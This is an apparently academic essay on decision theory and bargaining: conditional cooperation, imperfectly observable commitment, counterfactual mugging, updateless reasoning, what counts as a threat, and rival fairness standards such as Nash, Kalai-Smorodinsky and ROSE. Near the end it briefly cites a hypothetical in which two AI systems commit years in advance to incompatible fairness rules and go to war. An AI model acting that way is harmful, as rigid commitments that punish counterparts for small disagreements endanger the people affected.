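Conditional cooperators do better than defectors when p/e is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is the share of their meetings with each other in which they cooperate, e is the share of their meetings with defectors in which they are exploited, and r is their share of the population. The ratio p/e must be above 3 if they make up half the population and above 11 if they make up a tenth, and it must be above 2 however common they are. In Gauthier's illustration, they make up half the population, cooperate in two thirds of their meetings with each other, and are exploited in one fifth of their meetings with defectors. They average 1.23, and defectors average 1.20.

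The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this kind of recognition in 1993. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, in dollars. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to appear cooperative. Each participant predicted what the other two would do, and these 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

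*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) repeated the experiment in three versions with 60, 84 and 158 students. There was no sign of accurate prediction in the first version, but there was in the other two. The paper then combined all six known studies of this type, including the original, and found that the odds that a player predicted cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when the partner went on to cooperate as when the partner defected (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). The analysis leaves out players who openly promised to defect, whose partners always believed them.

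If players misjudge cooperators and defectors equally often, an odds ratio of 2.2 means they are right about 60% of the time. In Gauthier's formula, p could then be at most 0.6 and e would be about 0.4, so the ratio of p to e would be at most 1.5. That is too low for conditional cooperators to come out ahead in any population. An accuracy of 60% is also far below the 91% needed to make refusing the better policy in the ransom example. Even the top of the confidence interval corresponds to only about 65%.

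So half an hour of conversation between students is not enough, though it would be more than enough to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the forecasts followed people's decisions. Criminals who spend weeks inside a company's network may do much better, because they can read its insurance policy and board minutes and might learn more from these than from talking to someone face to face. Sparks and colleagues also found that players predicted cooperation too often, a habit that would lead someone to trust people too readily.

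### Commitments that others see imperfectly

A bargainer who doesn't want to rely on her character can instead take a visible step, such as signing a contract. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if there is even a slight chance that the other side will misperceive the move. Game theorists had long assumed that the other side sees such moves perfectly.

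The payoffs below come from Huck and Müller's *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), which bases its game on a similar example of Bagwell's. They resemble the profits of two competing firms. The leader chooses how much to produce, and then the follower does the same. Each cell gives the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower produces less | Follower produces the normal amount |
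|---|---|---|
| Leader produces more | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces the normal amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, her best response is to produce less when the leader produces more, and the normal amount otherwise. The leader therefore produces more and gets 4.80. If the follower doesn't see the choice, the leader does better with the normal amount whatever the follower does. The follower can foresee this, so both produce the normal amount, and the leader gets 3.20.

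Now suppose the follower receives a signal that is right 99% of the time. If she is certain that the leader has committed to producing more, she treats any signal to the contrary as an error and still produces less. Because she ignores the signal, the leader can break the commitment without affecting her behaviour, and get 6.40. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is the one where both produce the normal amount, as if she had received no signal.

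Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In this game, the leader can produce more 99% of the time and the normal amount 1% of the time. A signal that he is producing the normal amount is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, and the follower can respond to it by producing less about 49% of the time. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, and the leader averages 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger proved in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that in nearly all games of this type, with any number of players, at least one outcome under perfect observation can still be approximately reached in equilibrium when the noise is small.

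Commitment faces a similar difficulty when observing it is costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader, both sides get the same equilibrium payoffs as if she could not observe the leader at all, because a follower who is sure what she would see has no reason to pay to see it. It also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds an equilibrium involving randomisation that fully preserves this value when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether commitment works when observation is slightly imperfect, because the answer depends on which equilibrium people play.

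Huck and Müller tested this question at Humboldt University in Berlin. In each of three versions, 20 leaders and 20 followers played five rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. In the version with a perfect signal, followers read the leader's decision sheet. In the other two, leaders hid their choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the message on the outside was true.

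| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders who produced more in round 1 | Leaders who produced more in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

When the signal was unreliable, leaders learned to use the advantage of moving first more, which they would not have done if it had disappeared. In an extra session with a 90% signal and ten rounds, the number of leaders who produced more rose from 3 of 11 in the first round to 9 of 11 in each of the last three. With a perfect signal, some leaders seem to have varied their choices out of boredom.

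The followers' behaviour explains most of this. When the signal indicated that the leader was producing more, they almost always treated it as accurate, responding with the normal amount in only 16 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller could not rule out that experienced leaders were playing the equilibrium that involves randomising, but they had too few cases of the other signal to test properly whether followers were playing it too.

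In the experiment, false signals occurred only by chance, and everyone knew how often. A company, by contrast, chooses whether to announce that it never pays ransoms, and companies that would pay have the same reason to announce it. Attackers may therefore trust the announcement much less than the students trusted the envelopes, unless the company can show them something that would be hard to fake.

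## From what starting point is a policy chosen?

Even if opponents could read an agent's policy perfectly, she would still have to choose it. To find the policy that looks best from an earlier standpoint, she needs to know which earlier moment to reason from, what probabilities to use there, and what might happen afterwards. The puzzles specify all of this, but a wage dispute or a border crisis doesn't, and two reasonable people can make different assumptions about what is missing.

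### Paying for a lost coin toss

The standard puzzle about how far back to go when choosing a policy comes from Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor who is never wrong and never lies tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay on tails. She knew nothing about the game before the toss, and she will never meet him again.

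Parfit's hitchhiker has already had her lift when she pays, but this agent has received nothing and never will. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore both keep the $100. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

If the probability of heads is h, paying is the better policy when $10,000 × h is more than $100 × (1 − h), which is whenever h is above about 1%. The exact probability therefore hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when the agent estimates it. Suppose that after the toss, but before she had heard of the game, a friend with a high-speed camera told her that the coin had almost certainly landed tails, and she put the chance of heads at 0.5%. Paying loses $49.50 on average by that estimate, but gains $4,950 by the one she held at breakfast.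 Under updateless decision theory, she should use her prior, but a person has held different probabilities every day of her life, and it isn't obvious which of them are the prior.

Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, extends the story. The predictor comes back a week later and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. The agent's calculation gives the same result as before, since her prior still assigns heads a probability of one half. As long as she sticks to that prior, she has no reason to stop paying. If he calls every week for a year, she pays $5,200, even though she has known all along that the coin landed tails.

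She also has to consider whom else she might have met. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If she meets No-mega with probability n and the coin-tosser otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − n) and refusing is worth $10,000 × n, so refusing is the better policy when n is above about 33%. Another commenter replied that there could just as easily be a third predictor who rewards people for paying, which would cancel out No-mega. The two cancel out only if they are equally likely, and nobody has any evidence about whether they are.

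Real bargainers face a more ordinary version of this difficulty. A union that would strike over a low offer gets better offers from an employer who foresees the strike. But it may never hear from another company that also foresaw a strike and built its factory elsewhere. To rank its policies, the union has to estimate how likely such companies are, even though it has never met them.

### A coin toss made of arithmetic

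In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a sequel from the same year, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor asks for $100 because the digit is even (it is 8). If it had been odd, he would have paid $10,000 to an agent who would pay the $100 when it was even. Hardly anyone knows this digit, so odd and even seem equally likely until one looks it up. This kind of doubt is called logical uncertainty. Enough thinking would remove it, because the answer already follows from what one knows. The agent can therefore find out that she has lost by calculating the digit, without observing anything.

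This matters for negotiation because a bargainer can learn what the other side will do just by thinking about it, as in a commitment race. An agent who wants to choose from an earlier standpoint must therefore decide which of her own conclusions to act on, as well as which observations.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post from 2012, gives an argument for treating the digit exactly like the coin. It starts from a problem of Wei Dai's:

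1. A program that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the predictor, and the first program keeps the winnings.
2. The first program has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor pays when asked.
3. Choosing "pay" amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. A program that considers the two equally likely should accept.
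4. The successor should therefore pay, although by then it can see that the digit is even as easily as it can see that 2 + 2 = 4.

An agent that always does what it would have programmed itself to do must keep giving weight to a case it can prove impossible. If the predictor simply offered a bet on the digit, the agent should still calculate the digit before answering if it could. Acting on the result is awkward in the predictor's actual offer only because the payment depends on what the agent would have done had the digit been different.

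It is unclear whether there is any fact about what the agent would have done if the digit had been different. The 10,001st digit, for example, is 5. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, the predictor has to work out how she would have acted if that digit had been even. Nesov's predictor replaces the step in her program that tests the digit with the opposite answer and runs the rest. A commenter objected that the result depends on how the predictor does this, so there is no objective answer, just as there is none to what she would do if 1 were even. The commenter allowed that there is an answer to what she would do if someone *told* her the digit was even. The other side in a negotiation can often test how she responds to a claim, but it can seldom find out how she would have acted if her own reasoning had reached a different conclusion.

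### Better replies and more exploitation

Martín Soto draws the general lesson from these cases that an agent can respond better to her situation the more she lets her actions depend on what she learns, but that anyone who foresees her responses can exploit them. A driver does this when he commits to going straight because he expects the other driver to swerve.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, give a numerical example of this using a version of Chicken. A predictor forecasts Alice's policy and moves first, and Alice sees his move before making her own. She gets 0 if she drives straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he drives straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he expects her to drive straight whatever he does, and otherwise drives straight. A "crazy" predictor always drives straight. Let c be the probability that the predictor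 is crazy.

- If her policy is to drive straight whatever she sees, she gets 0 from a normal predictor and −10 from a crazy one, for an average of −10c.
- If her policy is to swerve when he drives straight, both kinds of predictor drive straight, and she gets −1.

Swerving is the better policy when c is above 10%. Soto claims that the right balance always depends on the agent's beliefs in this way, so there is no single rule, good for all beliefs, for how much an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns.

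Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't avoid the problem, because the procedure for deciding has the same problem. If it takes everything into account, an opponent can influence it through what the agent learns, and if it doesn't, she has still chosen in ignorance. She could do better if she knew where each piece of information would come up. For example, she could resolve to use the digit of pi if a quiz-show host asks for it, and to act as though she didn't know it if the predictor turns up. But this requires a list of the situations ahead of her, which she usually doesn't have.

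Yudkowsky disagreed that an updateless agent would be afraid to learn things. He told Soto that a rational agent never needs to avoid information unless somebody specifically punishes her for having it. In his view, information is otherwise dangerous only to agents who will reconsider their plans when they get it. An updateless agent responds to news the way her earlier self would have wanted, so she can safely look up the digit of pi and still pay.

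Soto agreed, and said that he had exaggerated the fear for lay readers. An updateless agent can read whatever she likes, but before reading can help her, she has to use her prior to settle which of her later acts will depend on what she reads. Alice can watch the predictor as closely as she wants, but whether she should swerve still depends on c. Two agents with different priors may also settle on policies that clash. So Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent doesn't need to look away, but that doesn't give her a prior, which is mostly what Soto's argument was about.

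Soto also doubts that more intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it can beat a particular human more easily, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. Cleverer parties get better at cooperating, but also at getting slightly more than the other side, and it is an open question which ability grows faster.

### Acting on calculations but not on observations

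A reader of Soto's argument proposed a compromise in which an agent acts on whatever it can calculate but remains updateless about what it observes. Such an agent would still pay the driver who brought it out of the desert. It would never have a reason to stop thinking, so nobody would gain by committing before thinking. It would lose money in the pi version of counterfactual mugging, but the reader expected such cases to be rare and was willing to accept the loss.

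Chicken is a harder test of the compromise. Suppose Alice sees the other driver throw out his steering wheel. This is an observation, so under the compromise she keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand, which may be to drive straight. Now suppose she instead works out, from things she has always known about him, that he will certainly drive straight. This is a calculation, so she acts on it and swerves. The danger is the same in both cases, but in the second he can get his way just by being predictable.

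In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who described commitment races, thought that ignoring empirical evidence deals with only one kind of race, because agents can also race one another through their reasoning alone. But he found it plausible that the compromise would make the problem milder.

Soto doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates truths of logic and meaning from truths of fact. The reader replied that one can define an agent that keeps a fixed prior over possible worlds and acts on any calculation it performs. That seems right for a program, but a company's analysts may combine accounts, gossip and arithmetic in a single forecast. Soto's other objection was that even if everyone drew the line in the same place, some agents might expect to gain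 by refusing to act on their calculations, and the rest would then have to decide how to respond.

### A case nobody listed

So far the agent has at least thought of everything that might happen. Now suppose that a company is choosing between a fixed policy of never paying ransoms and deciding each case as it arises. Let the second option be worth 0. In the cases the company has foreseen, which are all attacks on its data, the fixed policy gains it 1 on average. But one day attackers lock the controls of a chemical plant, which nobody had imagined, and sticking to the policy costs the company 20. If u is the chance that a dispute is of this unforeseen kind, the policy is worth

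(1 − u) × 1 − u × 20 = 1 − 21u

It is therefore worth having only if u is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

The company has no good way to estimate u, because its records cover only the kinds of dispute it has already had. If u were exactly 1 in 21, the company would still have a 38% chance of getting through 20 disputes without a surprise. That chance would fall below 5% only after 62 disputes, and by then the company might be facing different attackers. The estimated loss of 20 is no more certain, since nobody can estimate the loss from an event they haven't thought of. If the loss were 100, the limit on u would be 1 in 101.

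A cautious company can reserve some probability for "something else". Many philosophers consider such catch-alls defective, but de Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that this doesn't show that orthodox Bayesian reasoning can't cope with new ideas. A catch-all might make the company more reluctant to bind itself. But the company can't plan a sensible response to "something else" in advance, so it will still have to decide what to do about the chemical plant.

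In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn suggests that a strategy should respond to the states of mind in which the agent may later have to decide, including ones in which she has new desires or concepts. Strategies usually specify what to do in each external situation instead. The agent ranks her possible future points of view as superior, inferior or incomparable. Getting information or an education leads to a superior one, and forgetting or brainwashing to an inferior one. She should seek the superior ones, and guard against the inferior ones as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast.

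By this standard, the company should probably let managers who understand the threat to the chemical plant overrule a policy whose writers never considered it. But the standard is hard to apply in a dispute. A manager who has received a ransom note knows more than she did last year, but someone who wants her money chose to give her that information.

### Revising the prior

Macé and colleagues propose that an agent who thinks of a new possibility should revise her prior. She works out what probabilities she should have started with had she been aware of the possibility all along, then follows the policy that those probabilities would have favoured. They call such an agent open-mindedly updateless, and one who keeps following the old policy closed-minded.

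Suppose Alice has never imagined a crazy predictor. Her policy is to drive straight whatever she sees, and she expects any predictor to swerve. Then she sees the predictor drive straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors might always do so. Such a predictor need not be irrational, since he might have committed himself because of an idea of fairness she had never come across. If she is closed-minded, she still drives straight and they crash.

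If Alice is open-minded, she asks what c should have been. She swerves if her answer is 50% and drives straight if it is 5%, even though what she has just seen is strong evidence that the predictor is crazy. An act-level driver would use that evidence and swerve in either case. Alice's policy is still updateless because she has revised her list of possibilities and their starting probabilities without treating the predictor's move as evidence about which kind of predictor she has met.

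A normal predictor can take advantage of this. If he foresees that driving straight will make Alice think of a crazy predictor and then swerve, he drives straight. She gets −1, but she would have got 0 if she were closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the best policy by her revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They also describe an agent who returns to her old policy whenever a revision would let others exploit her, but they think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

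The payoffs support them in this example. Suppose c should have been 20%. By swerving, Alice loses 1 in the 80% of cases where she has met a normal predictor, and saves 9 in the 20% where she has met a crazy one. On average, she loses 0.8 to exploitation and saves 1.8 by being open-minded.

Kokotajlo objected that this doesn't solve the original problem. If agents revise their priors whenever somebody does something they hadn't imagined, others can gain by committing to outrageous strategies. The victim still gives in, even if she does so because her awareness has grown. The proposal's defenders replied that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have wanted to swerve then too. They added that opponents have an incentive to make her aware only of things she would have wanted to know from the start.

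That reply is convincing if Alice's revised prior is a good one. But she has to form it in the middle of the dispute, and her opponent has chosen which possibility she is thinking about. A blackmailer would draw attention to the chance that he is reckless and say nothing about other possibilities she may have missed. There is also no accepted method for working out what c should have been. One popular rule keeps the ratios between the old possibilities' probabilities unchanged when a new possibility is added. The rule doesn't settle how much probability the new possibility should get, and some philosophers argue that the ratios should sometimes change too.

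In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the proposal's originators said agents could also revise their priors after reflecting on how anyone should set them. This would let an agent correct a foolish starting point, but it would also give her opponents more to argue about. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to become closed-minded, for example because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily. Soto thinks their proposal helps identify partial commitments that look safe given what is known so far, but doesn't remove the trade-off.

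### Rules with escape clauses

Economists call a similar trade-off the choice between rules and discretion. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government that does what is best at each moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once people have built there, its best choice is to protect their houses with dams. People foresee this, so they build, though they would stay away if they believed the government would never build the dams.

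The same reasoning applies to inflation. Once firms and unions have agreed wages expecting stable prices, a central bank can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster. Firms and unions learn to expect this and agree higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A bank that uses its discretion to decide each time is reasoning at the act level, whereas a rule set in advance is a policy.

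A rule that works in ordinary years may be disastrous in a war or a banking crisis, so some rules have an escape clause. Suppose the company in the ransom example can drop its policy in a case unlike any it had foreseen, so it loses nothing in such a case. Suppose also that attackers suspect it will use the clause too readily, so the company keeps only 70% of its gain in ordinary cases.

| Chance of an unforeseen case | Average value of the fixed rule | Average value with the escape clause |
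|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| 4% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.63 |

The fixed rule is better only if the chance is below about 1.5%. The value of the rule with the clause hardly changes as the chance rises, which is useful to a company that can't estimate the chance. But the company has to be able to recognise an unforeseen case, and attackers have to believe that it won't call ordinary cases unforeseen.

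One way to discourage abuse is to attach a penalty to using the clause. The economist Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that a government can benefit from appointing a strict central banker whom it can overrule only by accepting a penalty. The government will then overrule the banker only in a serious crisis. The gold standard had a looser kind of escape clause. The Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold in 1797, during the war with France, and resumed at the old rate in 1821. Lenders who expected it to resume had less reason to see the suspension as a broken promise.

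But those lenders had not started the war to trigger the suspension. In a dispute, the other side can study the escape clause and try to create the emergency that releases the agent from her policy. The company could limit its clause to events that attackers can't cause, such as earthquakes. It would then need a list of such events, and its policy would still bind it when attackers locked the controls of the chemical plant.

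## What counts as a threat, and what is a fair share?

A policy such as "refuse threats" or "reject unfair offers" is useful only to an agent that can recognise threats and unfair offers. A ransom note is clearly a threat, but in most negotiations each side thinks its own demand is reasonable and the other's is extortion, so they are also arguing about what counts as a threat or an unfair offer.

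### Worse off than what?

Robert Nozick published both Newcomb's problem and the most influential modern article on coercion in 1969. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless she complies, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both need a baseline, the situation the proposal is compared with. Scott Anderson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug.

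Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner beats his slave every morning, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which forbids the beatings altogether.

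The two baselines give the reverse results in another of Nozick's cases, retold in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* A drug supplier who has always charged an addict $20 a dose now demands an unpleasant task as well. This is a threat if the baseline is their usual arrangement, but an offer if the baseline is what morality requires, which is that he supply no drugs. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes both proposals threats. That fits most people's intuitions, but it is awkward for a policy of refusing threats, because each side of a dispute can prefer the baseline that makes it the victim.

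A union whose contract has expired tells the company that its members will strike unless they get a 5% raise. Compared with what usually happens, this is a threat, because the company expected them to keep working at the old wage. But the members no longer owe the company any work, so compared with what it has a right to, they are offering their labour at a new price. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) summarises a similar point that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made against Nozick: a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he is only making them a poorer offer.

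Both baselines are reasonable. A company that refuses to give in to any threat would endure a long strike under one and bargain under the other. It could also use both, calling the strike a threat because the plant is normally open and defending its own lockout as an exercise of its rights. The union could likewise call the lockout a threat and defend the strike.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer would settle such cases by asking whether the proposal would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means asking whether it would violate her rights. The bargainers then have to agree about rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Anderson considers someone who could easily save a drowning swimmer and demands a fortune for it. If the swimmer has no right to rescue, the demand isn't a threat. Blackmail raises a similar difficulty, because a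 blackmailer who threatens to report a crime to the police is free to report it. Kiener writes in *Coercion* that some philosophers respond that tying the report to an unrelated demand is illegitimate.

Another drawback of going by what usually happens is that an extortionist can change it. The beatings are normal only because the slave owner has made them so. Likewise, a ransomware group encrypts a company's data before it asks for money, so providing the key in exchange for payment counts as an offer when compared with the company's situation after the attack.

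Policy-level reasoning suggests another baseline, which is what the other side would do if it were certain that the agent would never give in. The ransomware group would leave the company alone, so its demand is a threat. A landlord would still evict a tenant who doesn't pay, so his warning isn't one. This test is harder to manipulate, and it gives a sensible result for the strike. The members are making a threat if they would rather work at the old wage than lose their pay, but not if they would leave for better jobs anyway.

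But the company's refusal to pay 5% is also a threat by this test, as long as it would rather pay than have the plant stand idle. So is almost every firm position in a negotiation. In the used-car sale, the buyer who won't go above $5,300 would rather pay $5,500 than go without the car, and the seller who turns down $5,300 would rather take it than keep the car. In Chicken, a driver who ignored all such threats would also ignore a warning that the other will crash unless they toss a coin for who swerves, and two drivers like this would crash. An agent needs some idea of a fair share to decide which refusals to respect.

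### How the power to harm changes the terms

The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known account of what each side should expect. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. He measured each person's gain from the disagreement point and laid down conditions for the outcome:

- No other available deal would be better for both.
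- If the two are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- Removing deals they would not have chosen makes no difference.
- The units in which each person measures utility make no difference.

The only rule that meets all of these is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. When both sides value money in proportion to its amount, they gain equal sums. The used car, worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, therefore sells for $6,500.

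The disagreement point affects the price directly. If another buyer offers the seller $6,000, she can gain $1,000 without this deal. Only $2,000 is left to share, and the price rises to $7,000. Every extra dollar she would get if the talks failed raises the price by 50 cents, and so does every extra dollar she could make the buyer lose. This gives her a reason to find ways of hurting him.

Nash's 1950 theory left out threats by assuming that neither person could affect the other without their consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include them. The players first bind themselves to what they will do if the talks fail, which fixes the disagreement point, and then bargain from there.

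Suppose two firms can earn $100 million from a joint venture. If neither makes a threat, they get $50 million each. But the first firm could threaten a price war that would cost it $10 million and its rival $40 million. Compared with those losses, a deal gains the firms $150 million in total, which they split equally at $75 million each. The first firm ends up with $65 million and its rival with $35 million. If a price war started by the rival would cost the rival $30 million and the first firm $20 million, the rival makes no threat, because that would worsen its terms. In general, a threat improves a side's terms if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the side making it.

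The price war never happens, but the first firm must still be bound to start it, so it needs a way to arrange a contract or a bond. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players deal repeatedly and can write contracts.

Economists have built on this idea to measure what a player's position in a game is worth. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) describes this value as reflecting, among other things, the players' ability to threaten each other. The value may be a good forecast of what powerful firms get, but an agent that refuses to give in to threats can't use it as a standard of fairness, because a rival that accepts $35 million is giving in to a threat.

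### Two respected standards

Even without threats, two careful people can disagree about what is fair. Suppose a woman and a man are dividing $100, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. He values money in proportion to its amount. She is cautious, and would accept a certain $25 in place of an even chance of the whole $100. Let each person's utility run from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If her share of the money is s, her utility is x = √s and his is y = 1 − s, so the best available outcomes lie on the curve

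y = 1 − x²

Nash's rule maximises x × (1 − x²), which is largest where 1 − 3x² = 0. She gets a utility of 0.577, or $33.33, and he gets a utility of 0.667, or $66.67.

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975, that each side should get the same fraction of the most it could have got. Here the most either could get is 1, so x = 1 − x², and each gets a utility of 0.618. She receives $38.20 and he receives $61.80.

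There is a good argument against each rule. Suppose someone forbids her to take more than $50, though nobody had proposed giving her that much. Nash's rule still gives her $33.33, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's now gives her only $26.79, because the most she could get has fallen. But Nash's rule, unlike theirs, sometimes gives a person less after a change that raises the most she could get at every level of the other side's payoff.

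Now suppose she insists on $38.20 and he insists on $66.67. Their demands add up to $104.87, so they are incompatible. They disagree over less than $5, but both get nothing.

Two AI systems go to war in Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*. One might, for example, regard any demand for more than Nash's solution as bullying, and the other any demand for more than Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If the man and woman had committed to punishing bullies as these systems do, he would punish her for asking for $38.20, and she would punish him for asking for $66.67.

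Neither need have chosen a rule out of self-interest. Kokotajlo's systems make their commitments years before they meet, so they can't know which rule will favour them. If the man and woman had adopted each other's rules, he would ask for $61.80 and she for $33.33, so they would have no quarrel and $4.87 would be left over.

### The price of an honest disagreement

Yudkowsky's rule of accepting an unfair offer with a limited probability makes such disagreements much less destructive. If the man proposes Nash's division, which would give him 0.667, and the woman thinks he should get 0.618, she accepts with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or 92.7%. This keeps his average just below 0.618. They lose the $100 in the other 7.3% of cases, an average loss of about $7.30.

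The table also includes a woman who thinks they should split the money equally, which would give her a utility of 0.707 and him 0.5.

| Proposal | What the other side thinks is fair | Chance of acceptance | Average loss from the $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He proposes Nash's division | Kalai and Smorodinsky's | 92.7% | $7.30 |
| She proposes Kalai and Smorodinsky's | Nash's | 93.4% | $6.58 |
| He proposes Nash's | $50 each | 75.0% | $25.00 |
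| She proposes $50 each | Nash's | 81.6% | $18.35 |

These losses are far smaller than they would be if breakdown were certain, but in the first two rows the average loss is still greater than the $4.87 in dispute. Someone who accepted the other side's rule would save money in this one case, but she would also show future proposers that she gives way.

The calculation also requires each side to know the other's utilities. If the woman could convince the man that she isn't cautious, both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would give her $50. Since she would gain by pretending, he has reason to doubt her.

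### Looking for a common standard

Both problems would shrink if everyone used the same standard and it didn't reward threats. The ROSE value, a recent proposal, aims to be such a standard. For example, suppose a factory can dump waste in a river, which would cost a farmer downstream $50, and the farmer can do nothing but pay the factory not to. Under Nash's 1953 theory, how much he pays depends on how badly the factory could hurt him. Under the ROSE value, he pays just enough to leave the factory as well off as if it had followed its own interest and ignored him.

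| Effect of dumping on the factory | Farmer pays under Nash's 1953 theory | Farmer pays under the ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Costs it $1 | $24.50 | Nothing |
| Saves it $10 | $30.00 | $10.00 |

In the first row, the factory would dump only to extract money, and under the ROSE value it gets nothing for agreeing not to. In the second row, it would dump anyway, so the farmer has to compensate it for not dumping. The proposal's built-in baseline is therefore what the other side would do for its own sake.

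When both sides can act, an imagined random draw decides who moves first. The first mover assumes that the other will do what is best for himself, and pays him as little as possible to do what is best for the two of them together. The second mover can then propose a still better joint plan that guarantees the first mover what she would have got and leaves the second mover the rest. Each side's ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value is its average payoff over the possible orders.

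In the $100 example, the ROSE value gives the woman $44.44. At that division, she and the man fall equally far short of their best outcomes, if one converts between their utilities at the rate at which a small transfer of money would trade them. Unlike the other two rules, it gives the same answer if someone makes failure more painful for her. Suppose a breakdown would also cost her 0.5 on her utility scale:

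| Standard | Her share if a breakdown costs her nothing extra | Her share if it costs her a further 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (1950) | $33.33 | $18.86 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | $38.20 | $30.09 |
| ROSE value | $44.44 | $44.44 |
| Equal money | $50.00 | $50.00 |

This helps an agent that expects extortion, because the man gains nothing by finding ways to hurt her. But the ROSE value doesn't resist every threat. A player can still profit from a conditional threat, which harms the other side only if it responds in a way she dislikes. Her profit then depends on what she stands to gain, not on how much harm she can do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions. The inventor of the ROSE value suggests another round of bargaining to choose among them, but the two sides would then need a standard for that round too. No one has yet derived the ROSE value from basic assumptions about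 how agents behave.

The ROSE value also adds a fourth answer to the three that already existed for what a fair share is. The man gets $66.67 under Nash's rule and $55.56 under the ROSE value, so he would need a reason to switch.

Sometimes he wouldn't have to. If both people valued money in proportion to its amount, all four standards would give them $50 each. Many ordinary sales are close to this, which may be partly why they rarely lead to serious conflict. The standards produce different splits when the sides differ in how much they fear a loss or in how a breakdown in talks would affect them. Such differences are common in wage talks and more common in border disputes.

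DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents would converge on one standard, partly because he distinguishes problems posed by nature from problems posed by other agents in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Better science will help two countries that want to cure a disease agree on which vaccine works better, but it need not help them agree on how to divide a territory. He accepts that evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetric ideas of fairness, which treat both sides alike. But he isn't especially excited by the search for more appealing symmetric rules, because he is more worried about agents with an incentive to reject all of them.

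He may underestimate how strong a reason people have to give way when they disagree only slightly. If the woman demands $38.20 and the man insists on Nash's rule, she gets nothing. She would do better to ask for only $33.33 if she thought there was more than a 6.6% chance of meeting such a man. The man should give up Nash's rule if he thought there was more than a 7.3% chance that she would insist on $38.20. So where one rule is already common, most newcomers have good reason to adopt it, even if they prefer another.

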